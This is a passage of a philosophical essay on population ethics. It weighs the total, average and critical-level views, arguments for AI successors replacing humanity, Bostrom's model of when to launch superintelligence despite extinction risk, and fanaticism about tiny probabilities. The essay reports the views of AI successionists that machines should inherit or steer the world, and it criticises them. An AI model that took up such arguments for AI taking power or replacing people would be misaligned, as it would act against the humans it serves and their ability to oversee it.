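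Suppose the background contains Z beings with an average well-being of z, and our choice adds n people with an average of x. The overall average then changes by n(x − z)/(n + Z). If Z is very large compared with n, the denominator is almost the same for every option, so the ranking depends on n(x − z). This is the formula for a critical-level view with the background's average as the critical level. In a large enough world, ranking outcomes by average well-being therefore gives the same ranking as that critical-level view.

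Even a modest background population changes how our two paths rank. About 100 billion people have lived so far. If they averaged 20 good years each, the average over all of human history is about 48 good years on path A and 73 on path B, so path B is now better.

Counting animals would make the background population far larger. Tarsney and Thomas begin with a very cautious estimate that counts only mammals and assumes that 100 billion were alive at any time since the dinosaurs died out, with a tenth dying each year. This gives more than 10¹⁷ past individuals. Because a mouse may count for less than a person, they then scale the figure down for the number of neurons in the cortex and for length of life. That leaves about 20 trillion, thousands of times today's human population. With 20 trillion beings in the background at an average welfare of zero, path B scores almost nine times as high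 as path A, nearly the same ratio as on the total view.

Their example compares two ways of helping. One raises the well-being of 10 billion living people from 1 to 1.5, and the other prevents a catastrophe so that 10¹⁷ future people can live at a level of 2. With no background population, averaging makes the second only twice as valuable as the first. With a background of 10¹³ beings at zero well-being, the second is 4,000 times as valuable, and with 10²⁰ it is about 40 million times as valuable.

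Tarsney and Thomas argue that a defender of averages who ignores the background, and counts only those whom our choices can still affect, gives up the idea of making the world as a whole better. This restriction also leads to pointless conflicts. In one of their examples, two people share the same theory and information but act at different times, and the earlier one creates somebody with a bad life just to change the average that the later one will see. And the restriction might not shrink the background enough, because most of our choices make little difference to how many wild animals will live over the next century, or how well.

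Similar results hold for *variable value* views, on which each additional life adds less than the one before, and for several egalitarian views. The egalitarian views come to resemble *prioritarianism*, which gives extra weight to the well-being of the worse off and then adds everything up. Extra weight for 8 billion people who die at the halfway point is unlikely to outweigh 800 billion full lives.

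This makes it harder to avoid the total view's conclusion by changing how we combine well-being, but it doesn't show that the total view is correct. The critical level depends on how well off the background population is. It would be close to zero if that population is mostly small, short-lived animals, and could be almost anything if it is mostly advanced alien civilisations. If those aliens average more than about 79.6 good years, path A is better again. I find it very hard to believe that the lives of beings in other galaxies determine whether the deaths of 8 billion people here were worthwhile, and that seems like a reason to doubt averaging. The results don't cover person-affecting views, so those views are a more promising way to avoid the total view's conclusion for anyone willing to accept their other drawbacks.

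### When the successors are not human

On the total view, it doesn't matter whether the 800 billion are human. If they were digital minds or a newly evolved species with equally good lives, the sum would be the same. Simon Knutsson uses this to turn a well-known objection back on those who raise it.

*Negative utilitarianism*, the theory that we should only minimise suffering, seems to imply that anyone able to kill everyone painlessly should do so, because that would end all suffering. Ingemar Hedenius made this objection in Swedish in 1955 and R. N. Smart in English in 1958, and many philosophers have since treated it as a good reason to prefer traditional utilitarianism, which also counts happiness. Knutsson (2019) replies in *The world destruction argument* that traditional utilitarianism has the same problem. In a case he calls Suboptimal Earth, someone can painlessly kill every sentient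 being on the planet and replace them with new beings whose well-being adds up to slightly more. In Suboptimal Paradise, the victims live in a world without any suffering, and their replacements would be only a little happier. Traditional utilitarianism implies that the killing would be right in both cases.

Path B is Suboptimal Earth with a thousand-year gap in the middle. So a traditional utilitarian who dismisses negative utilitarianism because it implies that we should kill everyone needs to explain why path B is any different.

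One possible answer is that replacement isn't so terrible. Knutsson quotes the Swedish utilitarian Torbjörn Tännsjö, who imagines humans stepping down in favour of wiser and happier beings, until the night sky is full of blissful robots. Knutsson responds that a negative utilitarian can also describe future torture that extinction would prevent. He adds that people most easily accept killings that prevent something worse, such as putting down an injured animal or shooting a gunman who is about to fire. Killing people to make room for happier ones does not prevent something worse in this way.

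That is a strong point against replacement, but it helps negative utilitarianism less than Knutsson suggests. He also describes a paradise with some brief, mild suffering, and negative utilitarianism implies that it would be right to kill everyone there too. Killing people to prevent a few headaches is much harder to justify than killing a gunman to stop him. Knutsson can partly avoid this objection because he believes that positive well-being does not exist, so nobody in the paradise would lose anything good by dying. Few people will agree with him, and he accepts that the disagreement may rest on basic judgements that neither side can argue for further.

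A second answer is that killing everyone would never be the best option in practice. An attempt to replace humanity might fail, leaving no happy successors or a vast number of miserable ones, so a careful and peaceful approach would probably produce more well-being. Knutsson finds this plausible, but a negative utilitarian also has practical reasons for restraint. If only humans died, more wild animals might suffer, and if all animals died, creatures able to suffer might evolve again. He thinks these considerations don't give either theory much of an advantage.

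Some utilitarians also argue that people do more good by following firm rules against killing than by calculating the consequences in each case. Knutsson answers that, on their theory, killing everyone would still be the right act whenever it had the best results, and that if anyone should set the rules aside and calculate, it would be a president or company head making a decision on this scale.

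Knutsson's argument compares only theories that judge acts by their results. It does not challenge the view that people have rights which a larger total cannot override.

### What ends when a species ends

The philosopher Émile Torres separates two things that could be bad about human extinction: the process of going extinct, with its deaths and suffering, and the state of being extinct. Torres then sorts views on extinction into three groups.

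On *equivalence* views, extinction is exactly as bad as the process that brings it about. A war that kills everyone is the worst possible catastrophe because it has the most victims. If everyone freely decides not to have children, nothing bad has happened. On these views, the harm in path B ends when the last of the 8 billion dies, and the empty millennium and the lives after it make no difference.

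On *further-loss* views, being extinct is an additional loss, which many philosophers think is far larger than the deaths. But they disagree about what that loss consists of. If it is all the happiness that would have existed, the later lives in path B more than restore it. If it is the end of science, music and other long projects, or of any memory of the people who came before, it may be permanent. People who appear after a thousand empty years could be happy without knowing that we existed. They might dig up a library and continue some of our work, but nobody would have handed it down to them. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that valuing something is closely connected to wanting it to last. Someone who values a tradition in this way has no reason to regard a different one, begun from nothing, as its return.

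*Pro-extinctionists* think it would be better if humanity no longer existed, but most of them oppose killing. David Benatar, the best-known recent example, accepts only an extinction in which people stop having children. He would therefore object to the beginning of path B and to the 800 billion births at the end, but he would see the empty millennium as an improvement.

Torres also points out that the word "humanity" can hide a disagreement. Bostrom has defined it as intelligent life that originated on Earth, and Hilary Greaves and MacAskill use "human" to include descendants of a different species, even non-biological ones, if they have at least comparable moral status. By those definitions, machines could replace every living person without humanity going extinct. Two people may both say that we must prevent human extinction, though one would be content with a world of digital minds and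 the other would consider that extinction.

### The people who would welcome AI successors

Some people who work on AI want machines to succeed us. The journalist Sigal Samuel attended one of their meetings, a symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025, and describes it in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). Employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI were there, along with people from think tanks that influence American AI policy. Samuel calls people who want this *AI successionists*, and says they believe that AI is our rightful heir and that we should hand the world over to it, even if we go extinct as a result.

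Daniel Faggella, the market researcher who organised the symposium, argues for a "Worthy Successor". He thinks perhaps nothing in the universe is rarer or more precious than consciousness, by which he means being able to have experiences and to matter morally. He compares consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it. If AI could carry the flame further than we can, and have forms of bliss and moral value that we cannot imagine, he thinks we should let it. He does not welcome just any machine, though, and in *Building an AGI to Play the Longest Games* he says his interview series is about which posthuman intelligences "deserve to steer the future".

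Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on how machines learn from trial and error, gives a different argument, mostly about what will happen. *AI fear exaggerated* (Shanghai government, 2025) lists its four premises: there is no global consensus on how the world should be run, people will eventually create true intelligence, it will surpass human intelligence, and power naturally flows to the most intelligent. In his February 2026 talk *The future of AI*, Sutton said that we can see AI as "the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe". If so, he thinks we should embrace it with courage and pride.

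Even if all four premises are true, they don't show that the result would be good. Power has often gone to the people with the best weapons, but that doesn't mean their victims should have welcomed them. Sutton also has a separate moral argument: according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he believes it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves. That may well be right if they have experiences, but we could refuse to enslave them without giving them power over us.

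Related ideas have spread well beyond that symposium. Samuel traces some of them to *effective accelerationism*, a movement that began in 2022 and whose supporters want to develop AI as fast as possible. Its founder, Guillaume Verdon, has written that it has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". In October 2026 Elon Musk described humanity as a "biological bootloader" for superintelligence, a reference to the small program that starts a computer's main system. Torres (2026) reports in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that many readers took him to mean machines should replace us.

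Other people expect humans to survive but lose control. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes an employee of a large AI company who sees no alternative to permanent rule by a hopefully benevolent AI. He prefers that to everyone dying, which he fears most. He is resigned to humans losing power, which is very different from wanting AI to replace humanity.

Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, objects that Samuel's label covers too few people. Many in Silicon Valley reject AI successionism but still want posthumans to take over from our biological species. They want to become those posthumans themselves, for example by uploading their minds to computers. This difference is ethically important because, if uploading really preserved the person, those who uploaded would receive the benefit themselves, as a surgical patient does. Everyone left behind would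 be in the position of the 8 billion.

Hardly any of these people defend path B. Sutton wants "decentralized cooperation", which he thinks could let both AI and humans flourish, and he opposes control based on fear. Tännsjö writes of humans stepping down, and Knutsson thinks Tännsjö may mean a gradual and peaceful replacement. In *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, a former believer's account of the arguments, Shapiro (2026) describes Faggella's position as a duty to create a superior species "and then step aside", which leaves open what would happen to people who refused. But Samuel met an AI researcher who said it would be fine if no humans survived, because AI systems learned from human writing and so the human spirit would live on.

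None of them argues for an interval without experience, and Faggella's image of the flame counts against one, because the second torch has to be lit before the first goes out. If all experience ended for a thousand years, whatever came next would be a new flame that humanity had not passed on.

### Objections to stepping aside

Samuel's main objection is that value is always value to someone and does not come from "some cosmic vantage point." Humans are valuable to us, so we don't have to give way to beings that would score higher on a universal scale. Successionists regard this as prejudice. In 2015, Larry Page, one of Google's founders, accused Musk of "speciesism" for not wanting digital minds to take over.

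The accusation would be fair if Samuel were claiming that the suffering of machines doesn't matter, but people can favour their own without believing that. A mother who refuses to exchange her son for a happier child does so because she loves him, not because she thinks the other child matters less. She would be a worse mother if the other child's greater happiness could change her mind. Such partiality gives humans a reason not to step aside, though it would not entitle them to mistreat any successors who already existed. People can also reject replacement without appealing to partiality, since on a person-affecting view the successors gain nothing by coming into existence.

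A more practical worry is that the successors might not have experiences. A machine could prove theorems, run factories and settle other planets without experiencing anything. If the successors are like that, path B never reaches its 800 billion lives, and the dead zone lasts forever, however much the machines do. The human writing that comforted Samuel's researcher does not answer this worry, because a library also contains human writing, and nobody thinks a library could carry on for us after we had gone. Faggella should take the worry especially seriously, because in his view consciousness is the whole point of having a successor.

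The handover might also fail. Somebody or something has to start the second half of path B after a thousand years in which nobody is around to make repairs. If dormant machines had a 0.1 percent chance of failing each year, they would have about a 37 percent chance of lasting that long. At 0.5 percent a year, their chance of lasting falls below 1 percent.

These doubts may not be decisive for someone who holds the total view. Path B matches path A in expected value if the chance that the 800 billion good lives occur is about 10.5 percent. With the machines that have a 0.1 percent failure rate, the chance would be higher than that even if there were only a one-in-three chance that the beings they created would be conscious and live well. On the total view, path B would then be better in expectation, although there would be a seven-in-eight chance that 8 billion people had died for nothing.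 If the successors might instead be miserable, the chance of good lives has to exceed the chance of equally bad ones by about 10.5 percentage points.

It also matters who makes these estimates. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggests that people who build AI feel a tension between their work and its dangers, and so are drawn to stories in which they are the heroes and the future will be good. This doesn't show that successionism is false, since people can have self-serving reasons for believing something true. But wishful thinking could easily distort estimates of whether the successors would be conscious and whether the handover would work. A mistake about either would be impossible to correct if the people who made it were dead.

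## What if the people put at risk are the ones who stand to gain?

On path B, 8 billion people lose half their lives and get nothing in return. A transition that endangered people for their own benefit would be easier to defend, as surgery is. Nick Bostrom, whose *Astronomical Waste* put safety far ahead of speed, later examined such a case in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He asks when it would be best to launch a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, if we count only the interests of people who already exist.

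Bostrom compares the launch to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal". A heart patient who refuses a bypass has a small chance of dying each day, and the chances add up. The operation carries a much larger immediate risk of death, but may give the patient many healthy years. He thinks this is a better analogy than Russian roulette, because a roulette player can stay safe by refusing to play. People now alive would not be safe without the launch, since about 170,000 of them die every day.

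### The 97 percent result

Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence today with never launching it. Without superintelligence, he estimates that the average person would live another 40 years, which is roughly global life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). With it, he assumes that medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. At that risk, about 0.07 percent a year, people would live about another 1,400 years on average.

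Suppose the launch has a probability x of killing everyone immediately. The average person can then expect (1 − x) × 1,400 more years with a launch and 40 without one. The launch raises life expectancy if 1 − x is greater than 40/1,400, or about 2.9 percent, which means the risk of universal death must be below about 97 percent. If life after the launch is also better, this cut-off rises.

| Remaining life after a successful launch | Same quality of life | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
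|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97.1 percent | 98.6 percent | 99.7 percent |
| 60 years | 33.3 percent | 66.7 percent | 93.3 percent |

The second row shows how much the acceptable risk depends on the assumed benefit. If a superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the highest risk worth taking would be one in three. By the same formula, ten extra years would justify a risk of 20 percent, and five years 11 percent. Unless life also became several times better, the case for an enormous gamble requires a cure for ageing, not just better treatments for cancer and heart disease. Bostrom calls 1,400 years conservative because a superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infections, but the figure is still a guess about what a machine that nobody has built could do for medicine.

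### How long to wait

People could also launch later, after more work on safety. In Bostrom's timing model, each person has a 1 in 40 chance of dying in any year before the launch and a 1 in 1,400 chance in any year after a successful one. The risk that the launch kills everyone falls by a fixed proportion with each year of delay.

Suppose that risk is 20 percent today and safety work cuts it by a tenth each year. Waiting a year lowers the risk to 18 percent and raises the chance of success from 80 to 82 percent. That is an improvement of one-fortieth, but one person in forty dies during the year and misses the benefits. The two effects almost cancel out, so the best delay is only eight months. If the risk starts at 50 percent, the first year of waiting raises the chance of success from 50 to 55 percent, an improvement of a tenth, and the best delay is 9.4 years.

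In general, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), where m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after the launch, and r is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk (about 0.105 for a cut of 10 percent a year). The next table applies this formula to a risk that starts at 50 percent.

| Yearly cut in the risk | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
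| 1 percent | None | 50 percent |
| 10 percent | 9.4 years | 19 percent |
| 50 percent | 3.9 years | 3.4 percent |
| 90 percent | 1.7 years | 1 percent |
| 99 percent | 11.9 months | 0.5 percent |

Very slow and very fast progress both favour an early launch. When safety work removes only 1 percent of the risk each year, waiting a year raises the chance of success from 50 to 50.5 percent. That is too little to make up for the deaths in the meantime, so it is best to launch immediately, despite an even chance of killing everyone. When safety work removes 99 percent of the risk each year, almost all the danger is gone within a year and there is little reason to wait longer. Long delays are best when the risk is very high and progress is slow. If the risk starts at 99 percent and falls by 0.1 percent a year, the best delay is 58 years, and if it never falls, it is best never to launch.

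The assumed death rate of 2.5 percent a year overstates the harm of waiting. Bostrom's 170,000 deaths a day come to 62 million a year, or about 0.8 percent of the people alive. The average person may well have 40 years left, but most people are fairly young, and their deaths will mostly come in later decades. A constant death rate counts many of those deaths too early. If we put 0.8 percent into the formula, and safety work cuts the risk by a tenth each year, it is best to wait until the risk falls to about 6 percent rather than 19 percent. The eight-month delay in the first example becomes roughly ten years.

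### What the other assumptions change

Bostrom then adds complications to the model. The delays below come from the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, for four combinations of today's risk and how much that risk falls each year.

| Version of the model | 20% risk, cut 10% a year | 50% risk, cut 1% a year | 50% risk, cut 10% a year | 80% risk, cut 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 8 months | None | 9.4 years | 14.3 years |
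| Discounting at 3% a year | 2.6 years | 29.1 years | 11.3 years | 75.8 years |
| Discounting, life twice as good | None | None | 6.7 years | 27.1 years |
| Discounting, life twice as good, diminishing returns | 1.1 years | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 31.7 years |
| Discounting, life ten times as good | None | None | 4.1 years | 2.6 months |

Here people discount the later years of their own lives, which makes a large difference because almost all of the 1,400 years are far away. At 3 percent a year, the 1,400 years count for less than twice as much as the 40 years people would otherwise have, and the cut-off in the simple model falls from 97 percent to 44 percent. Bostrom says changes like this one don't change his basic result. That is true of many of the delays, but not of the 97 percent cut-off.

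A better life after the launch makes it worth launching sooner. But with the same discount rate and a risk that falls by a tenth each year, an immediate launch is never best if the risk is above 34 percent, however good life would be afterwards. Above that level, the better chance of reaching the new life outweighs what people lose by waiting a short time. If the improvement is large enough, a higher discount rate shortens the best delay instead of lengthening it, because impatient people want the better life to start soon. For example, if life becomes twice as good and the risk starts at 50 percent and falls at the same rate, raising the discount rate from 1.5 to 5 percent shortens the best delay from 7.7 to 5.7 years.

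Diminishing returns mean that ten more years are worth more to someone who would otherwise live 30 than to someone who would otherwise live 1,390. Few people would toss a coin to decide whether they die now or live twice as long. When Bostrom includes a typical estimate of this effect from health economics, most delays become moderately longer. The remaining risks are still very large. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the launch has a 20.6 percent chance of killing everyone. If it falls by only 1 percent a year, that chance is 47.9 percent.

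Giving priority to the worse off favours an earlier launch, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and often less time to wait. Bostrom does not put a number on this effect, but his basic formula shows how much people's interests differ. With a 50 percent risk that falls by a tenth each year, someone who expects to live another 10 years should want to wait about four months, while someone who expects to live another 60 should want to wait almost 13 years.

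If a person who reaches about 70 has had a full life and gains little from living longer, the young would have the most to lose from a failed launch, and the best delay would be much longer. Bostrom rejects this view because he thinks it confuses old age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

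### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

In the model so far, safety improves at a steady rate. Bostrom thinks it will improve fastest just after developers build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly human-level abilities in every area, because researchers will then be able to study the system itself. He therefore separates the time it takes to build AGI from any pause before deploying it widely.

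In Bostrom's main scenarios, safety work during the pause cuts the risk at a rate of 70 percent a year for about four months, then 25 percent for a year, 5 percent for five years and 2 percent after that. The first 16 months remove almost half the risk, and the next five years remove less than a quarter of what is left. The best pause often lasts about four months or 16 months because the assumed rate of progress drops at those points. His advice, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to move quickly towards AGI and then be ready to pause before deploying it.

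Following the first half of that advice can raise the risk of killing everyone. Suppose AGI is ten years away, launching it today would carry a 50 percent risk, and safety work cuts that risk by 5 percent a year until AGI arrives. In Bostrom's model, the best pause after AGI arrives is then 16 months, and the risk at launch is about 16 percent. If people could build AGI immediately, the best choice in the model would be to do so and launch after the same pause. The launch would come ten years sooner, but the risk would be 26 percent.

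Bostrom also considers safety tests that a dangerous system is more likely to fail. The best launch date then depends on the results, coming sooner if the system passes and later if it fails. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 1.5 to 3 years and reduces the average risk at launch from 15.1 to 11.5 percent. Testing helps only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

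He is also wary of government-imposed pauses. A pause might come too early, drive the work into secret or military projects, or turn into a permanent ban. He says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

### Objections to the model

Bostrom also posted the paper on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk. One commenter asked why we should assume that everyone would gain a longer life. This matters because the model depends only on average life expectancy. If a tenth of people got 1,400 years and everyone else still had 40, the average would be 176 years, and launching would raise it at any risk below 77 percent. Nine people in ten would be risking their lives for someone else's benefit, so the comparison with surgery would no longer hold. Bostrom accepts that some countries and individuals might benefit more than others, but he doesn't address the question.

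Another commenter, cousin_it, objected that the model includes no outcome worse than death. A small group might control the AI and keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If such a life lasted 1,400 years and was as bad as the hoped-for life is good, a launch would be worthwhile only if the good outcome was at least 2.9 percentage points more likely than the bad one. A launch with a 97 percent chance of failure could not meet that condition if even a tenth of the failures ended in servitude.

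Medicine might also extend lives without superintelligence, and with less harm. Bostrom says that if we became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90 percent within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching superintelligence. A commenter complained that he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is. Bostrom replied that progress has been slow so far, though AI short of superintelligence might speed it up.

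The most criticized omission is future generations. In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström finds it startling in a philosopher known for stressing the far future. A LessWrong commenter reran the basic model on the assumption that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of everyone who might come later. With a 20 percent risk that falls by a tenth each year, the best delay rose from eight months to 11 years. Life expectancy fell from 1,120 to 1,008 years, and the risk of extinction at launch fell from about 19 to about 6 percent. The average sacrifice is small, but under the model's death rate, about a quarter of the people now alive would die during the wait.

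An earlier paper, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021), similarly found that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole, but that people who cared only about their own survival should accept a higher risk.

Some readers welcomed the focus on people alive today. One wrote that a pause would deprive billions of them of medical progress, and that the LessWrong community avoids facing this. The commenter thought that any theory that gives full weight to vast numbers of possible people makes the living count for almost nothing. But the commenter also conceded that the case for moving faster depends largely on the risk being low, and so was far from defending a gamble at 50 percent.

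But the living care about more than the length and quality of their own lives, so counting only them doesn't settle the matter in Bostrom's favour. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit pointed out that people want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom answered that people also love their parents, who would benefit from an earlier launch, so concern for family may roughly cancel out. He granted that a wish for the world to continue would need a separate analysis.

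Häggström guesses that most people would refuse even a 1 percent risk of an AI apocalypse in return for a chance to live to 1,000. If they cared only about their own lifespan, refusing that risk for Bostrom's 1,400 years would mean they valued those years barely 1 percent more than the 40 they already expect. More likely, they object to everyone else dying too, or don't believe the offer.

### Objections to how people might use it

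Other objections would remain even if every number in the model were right. One LessWrong commenter pointed to a footnote in which Bostrom says that the risk can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. In the model, a launch with a 97 percent chance of killing everyone is then equivalent to one that is certain to kill 97 percent of people and gives the rest 1,400 years. Most people would find the second launch monstrous, but the first is worse for anyone who cares about future generations, because the second leaves survivors.

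Bostrom replied that the simple model was meant to show only that launching would raise life expectancy under the stated assumptions, not that a 97 percent risk is "acceptable". He added that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from letting technology advance, and that the killing would leave the survivors and the dead with very unequal lives. Both points are fair, but they rely on moral considerations that the model leaves out. His abstract also says that "even high catastrophe probabilities are often worth accepting", so readers had some reason to think he was recommending such risks.

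Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected that Bostrom treated a narrow moral view as a reasonable basis for public decisions. He argued that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have risked everything for slim chances of immortality, and that if they had, humanity would probably have died out long ago. Bostrom said he would not defend the view as correct all things considered, but thought it should be weighed alongside others. He also argued that governments act more as if they cared about their present citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live. Habryka agreed, but said that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction.

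Häggström calls Bostrom's statement that he is considering only existing people a "deniability clause", because it lets Bostrom disown conclusions that others may act on. The thought of policymakers reading the paper gives Häggström nightmares, and he worries that it will encourage Anthropic's Dario Amodei to press ahead. Kulveit expected people to quote the surgery comparison and the slogan without the qualifications, and Bostrom admitted that this was plausible.

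Häggström's main complaint is that Bostrom never mentions consent. Häggström thinks that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but that a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone launches a superintelligence. When Kulveit raised a similar worry, Bostrom replied that patients make the final decision about surgery but can still use an analysis of the risks, and that such an analysis is useful for AI too, whoever ought to decide. That justifies doing the analysis, but it doesn't entitle anyone to act on it. One heart patient can wait for a better surgeon while another goes ahead, but launching a superintelligence would expose everyone to the risk at the same time, whether they would have preferred to wait four months or 13 years.

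## Can a tiny chance of a vast future outweigh near-certain harm?

When Bostrom counted only people now alive, the riskiest gamble he considered worthwhile still had about a 3 percent chance of success. If we also count everyone who might ever live, a far smaller chance can be enough to justify the gamble. Someone could then defend a dead zone while admitting that it will almost certainly bring no later benefit.

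### Pascal's wager and Pascal's mugging

The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that it makes sense to live as a believer even if God probably doesn't exist. A believer gives up something finite, such as some pleasures, for a chance at an eternity in heaven. Any chance of an infinite reward, however small, has infinite expected value, so it outweighs any finite loss.

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) gets the same result without any infinities, so one can't avoid it by arguing that infinite rewards are impossible or that we shouldn't trust arithmetic that involves infinity. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him by magic. Pascal puts the chance that the man has magic powers and will keep any promise at one in 10 quadrillion. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal. The mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion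 extra happy days, which is 100 days in expectation in exchange for one. Pascal can find no flaw in the calculation and hands over the wallet.

Pascal at first trusted larger promises less, and he might have done better to continue. He gave the mugger one chance in a thousand of repaying ten times the wallet's contents, but a much lower chance of repaying 2,000 times, because he doubted that the man had so much money. If his trust had kept falling at least as fast as the promises grew, no promise would have been large enough to persuade him. But he later gave every possible promise the same probability, so the mugger could persuade him by promising more.

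That defence works well against strangers who invent their own numbers, but less well when the size of the prize is based on astronomy. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub wants a free pint and, without invoking magic, appeals to the tiny chance that an everyday action could affect humanity's long-term future.

### Eight billion lives against one chance in a trillion

Suppose a transition would kill all 8 billion people now alive but has a one-in-a-trillion chance of leading to a vast, happy civilisation that could not arise otherwise. If every life counts equally, the expected gain equals the loss when that civilisation contains 8 × 10²¹ lives.

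Bostrom's figures for the Virgo Supercluster imply room for 10²³ people at a time. Even if only one generation ever lived, a one-in-a-trillion chance of that future would be worth 100 billion lives in expectation, more than twelve times the 8 billion lost. Bostrom later suggested that a civilisation spread among the stars could support at least 10⁵² lives in digital form. Tarsney (2023) quotes this figure in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*. The same chance would then be worth 10⁴⁰ lives. In both cases, the chance that the 8 billion people die for nothing is 99.9999999999 percent.

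Similar calculations come up in arguments about charity. *A Case Against Strong Longtermism* takes an estimate by Greaves and MacAskill that 10²⁴ people may live in the future, and compares spending to reduce the risk of extinction with donating to health charities that save a life for about $4,000. On those figures, it would be worth spending the entire annual output of the United States to cut the risk of extinction by about five chances in a quadrillion.

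In philosophy, *fanaticism* is the view that any chance of a good, however small, is better than any sure good, provided the possible good is large enough. Almost everyone accepts something similar on a small scale. Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, describes a woman who skips her mother's birthday party because she has a cough. It is probably an allergy, but it might be COVID-19, and her grandfather will be there. Staying home probably makes no difference, but she is still right to do it. Fanatics think the same reasoning holds however small the probability, as long as the stakes are high enough.

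### The chain of trades

If value has no upper limit, maximising expected value leads to fanaticism. But people who reject expected value face another argument for fanaticism. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine that God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that has a 99.9 percent chance of giving ten years. He then keeps offering swaps, each for ten times as many years and a chance of success 0.1 percent lower than the last.

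| Trades accepted | Years of happy life if the ticket works | Chance that it works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 percent |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9 percent |
| 693 | 10⁶⁹³ | About 50 percent |
| 4,603 | 10⁴⁶⁰³ | About 1 percent |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | Less than 1 in 10²¹ |

Each trade looks excellent, and someone who accepts them all dies that night.

The same chain of reasoning applies to other people's lives. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) begins with one stranger we can save for certain. It seems better to have a 99.9999 percent chance of saving 10 billion people, and better again to accept another tiny drop in probability to save vastly more people. After about 28 million such steps, the chance of saving anyone is below one in a trillion. An advocate could similarly lead us from a risk everybody would accept to a transition that will almost certainly kill everyone for nothing.

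Beckstead and Thomas prove that we can respond in only three ways. We can be *reckless* and agree that the last ticket is better than the first, a view also called fanaticism. We can be *timid* and refuse a trade somewhere along the chain, which means that for some prize, no finite increase in its size could make up for a slight fall in its probability. Or we can deny that "better than" is *transitive*, and say that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first.

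### What each response costs

Someone who gives up transitivity and prefers the first ticket to the last is easy to exploit. The devil can charge them a small fee to exchange the last ticket for the first and then offer all the trades again. They accept every offer and end up holding the last ticket again, poorer by the fee.

Recklessness has stranger consequences. Suppose someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, and we save two lives if that happens on the first toss, four if on the second, eight if on the third, and so on. Each possibility adds one life to the expected total, so the total is infinite, but any actual result is finite. Anyone who maximises expected lives saved would therefore prefer this gamble, called the St Petersburg gamble, to every result it could have. After playing one such gamble, they would trade the result, whatever it was, for a chance to play a second, even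 though the two gambles are equally good. Beckstead and Thomas show that every reckless theory leads either to gambles like this or to something worse, whether or not the theory uses expected value.

Recklessness also leads back to Pascal's original wager, because if a tiny chance of a large finite prize is better than a sure good, the same chance of an infinite prize must be better still. Wilkinson imagines a donor with $2,000, who could buy bednets that would certainly save one person from malaria, or fund research into computers made of positronium, an exotic form of matter. The research has a minute chance of allowing infinitely many blissful lives in the distant future. A fanatic must fund it, even if that chance is one in 10¹⁰⁰. So anyone who would accept a dead zone for a small chance of filling the galaxies should also give up a future in which we fill them for any chance of an infinite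 one.

Timidity also leads to trouble, though it sounds more like common sense. Suppose we have a 10 percent chance of winning a raffle, and 1,000 people will be saved if we win. A timid person might say that no prize, however large, would make a raffle with a 9.9 percent chance of winning better than this one. Suppose the organisers then change the prize, so that if we win, there is a 99 percent chance that they save 10,000 people and a 1 percent chance that they save 999. That is plainly better. The next change raises the 10,000 to 100,000 and lowers the 999 to 998. After 1,000 changes like these, we have a 9.9 percent chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ people, and otherwise we save no one. Every change made the raffle better, but the timid person has to say that the final version is no better than the first.

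Limits on value are the most natural reason for being timid, but they can give absurd results even when the gamble is a coin toss. Suppose 10 billion years of happy life take a person almost to the limit of how good a life can be. One gamble offers those years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. Another offers 10⁸⁰ happy years on heads, and an hour and one second of misery on tails. The second gamble then counts as worse, because the extra second of misery outweighs all the extra happy years.

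### Do events far away matter?

Timid theories can also make our choices depend on events we cannot affect. If value has a limit, how close the world is to that limit depends partly on how well things went in remote galaxies or in ancient Egypt. Lifting hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty might add almost no value because enough good things happened elsewhere or long ago. Averaging views have a similar problem, and many people find this dependence the most persuasive reason to accept a reckless theory instead.

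Wilkinson strengthens the case for fanaticism with an example about the ancient Indus Valley. He shows that if fanaticism is false, some risky option is no better than a safe one when we consider them alone, but becomes better once we are uncertain enough about how well people lived in the distant past. Yet whatever we learned from researching that history, we would conclude that the risky option was no better after all. Wilkinson thinks it absurd to prefer an option when we already know that learning more would change our minds.

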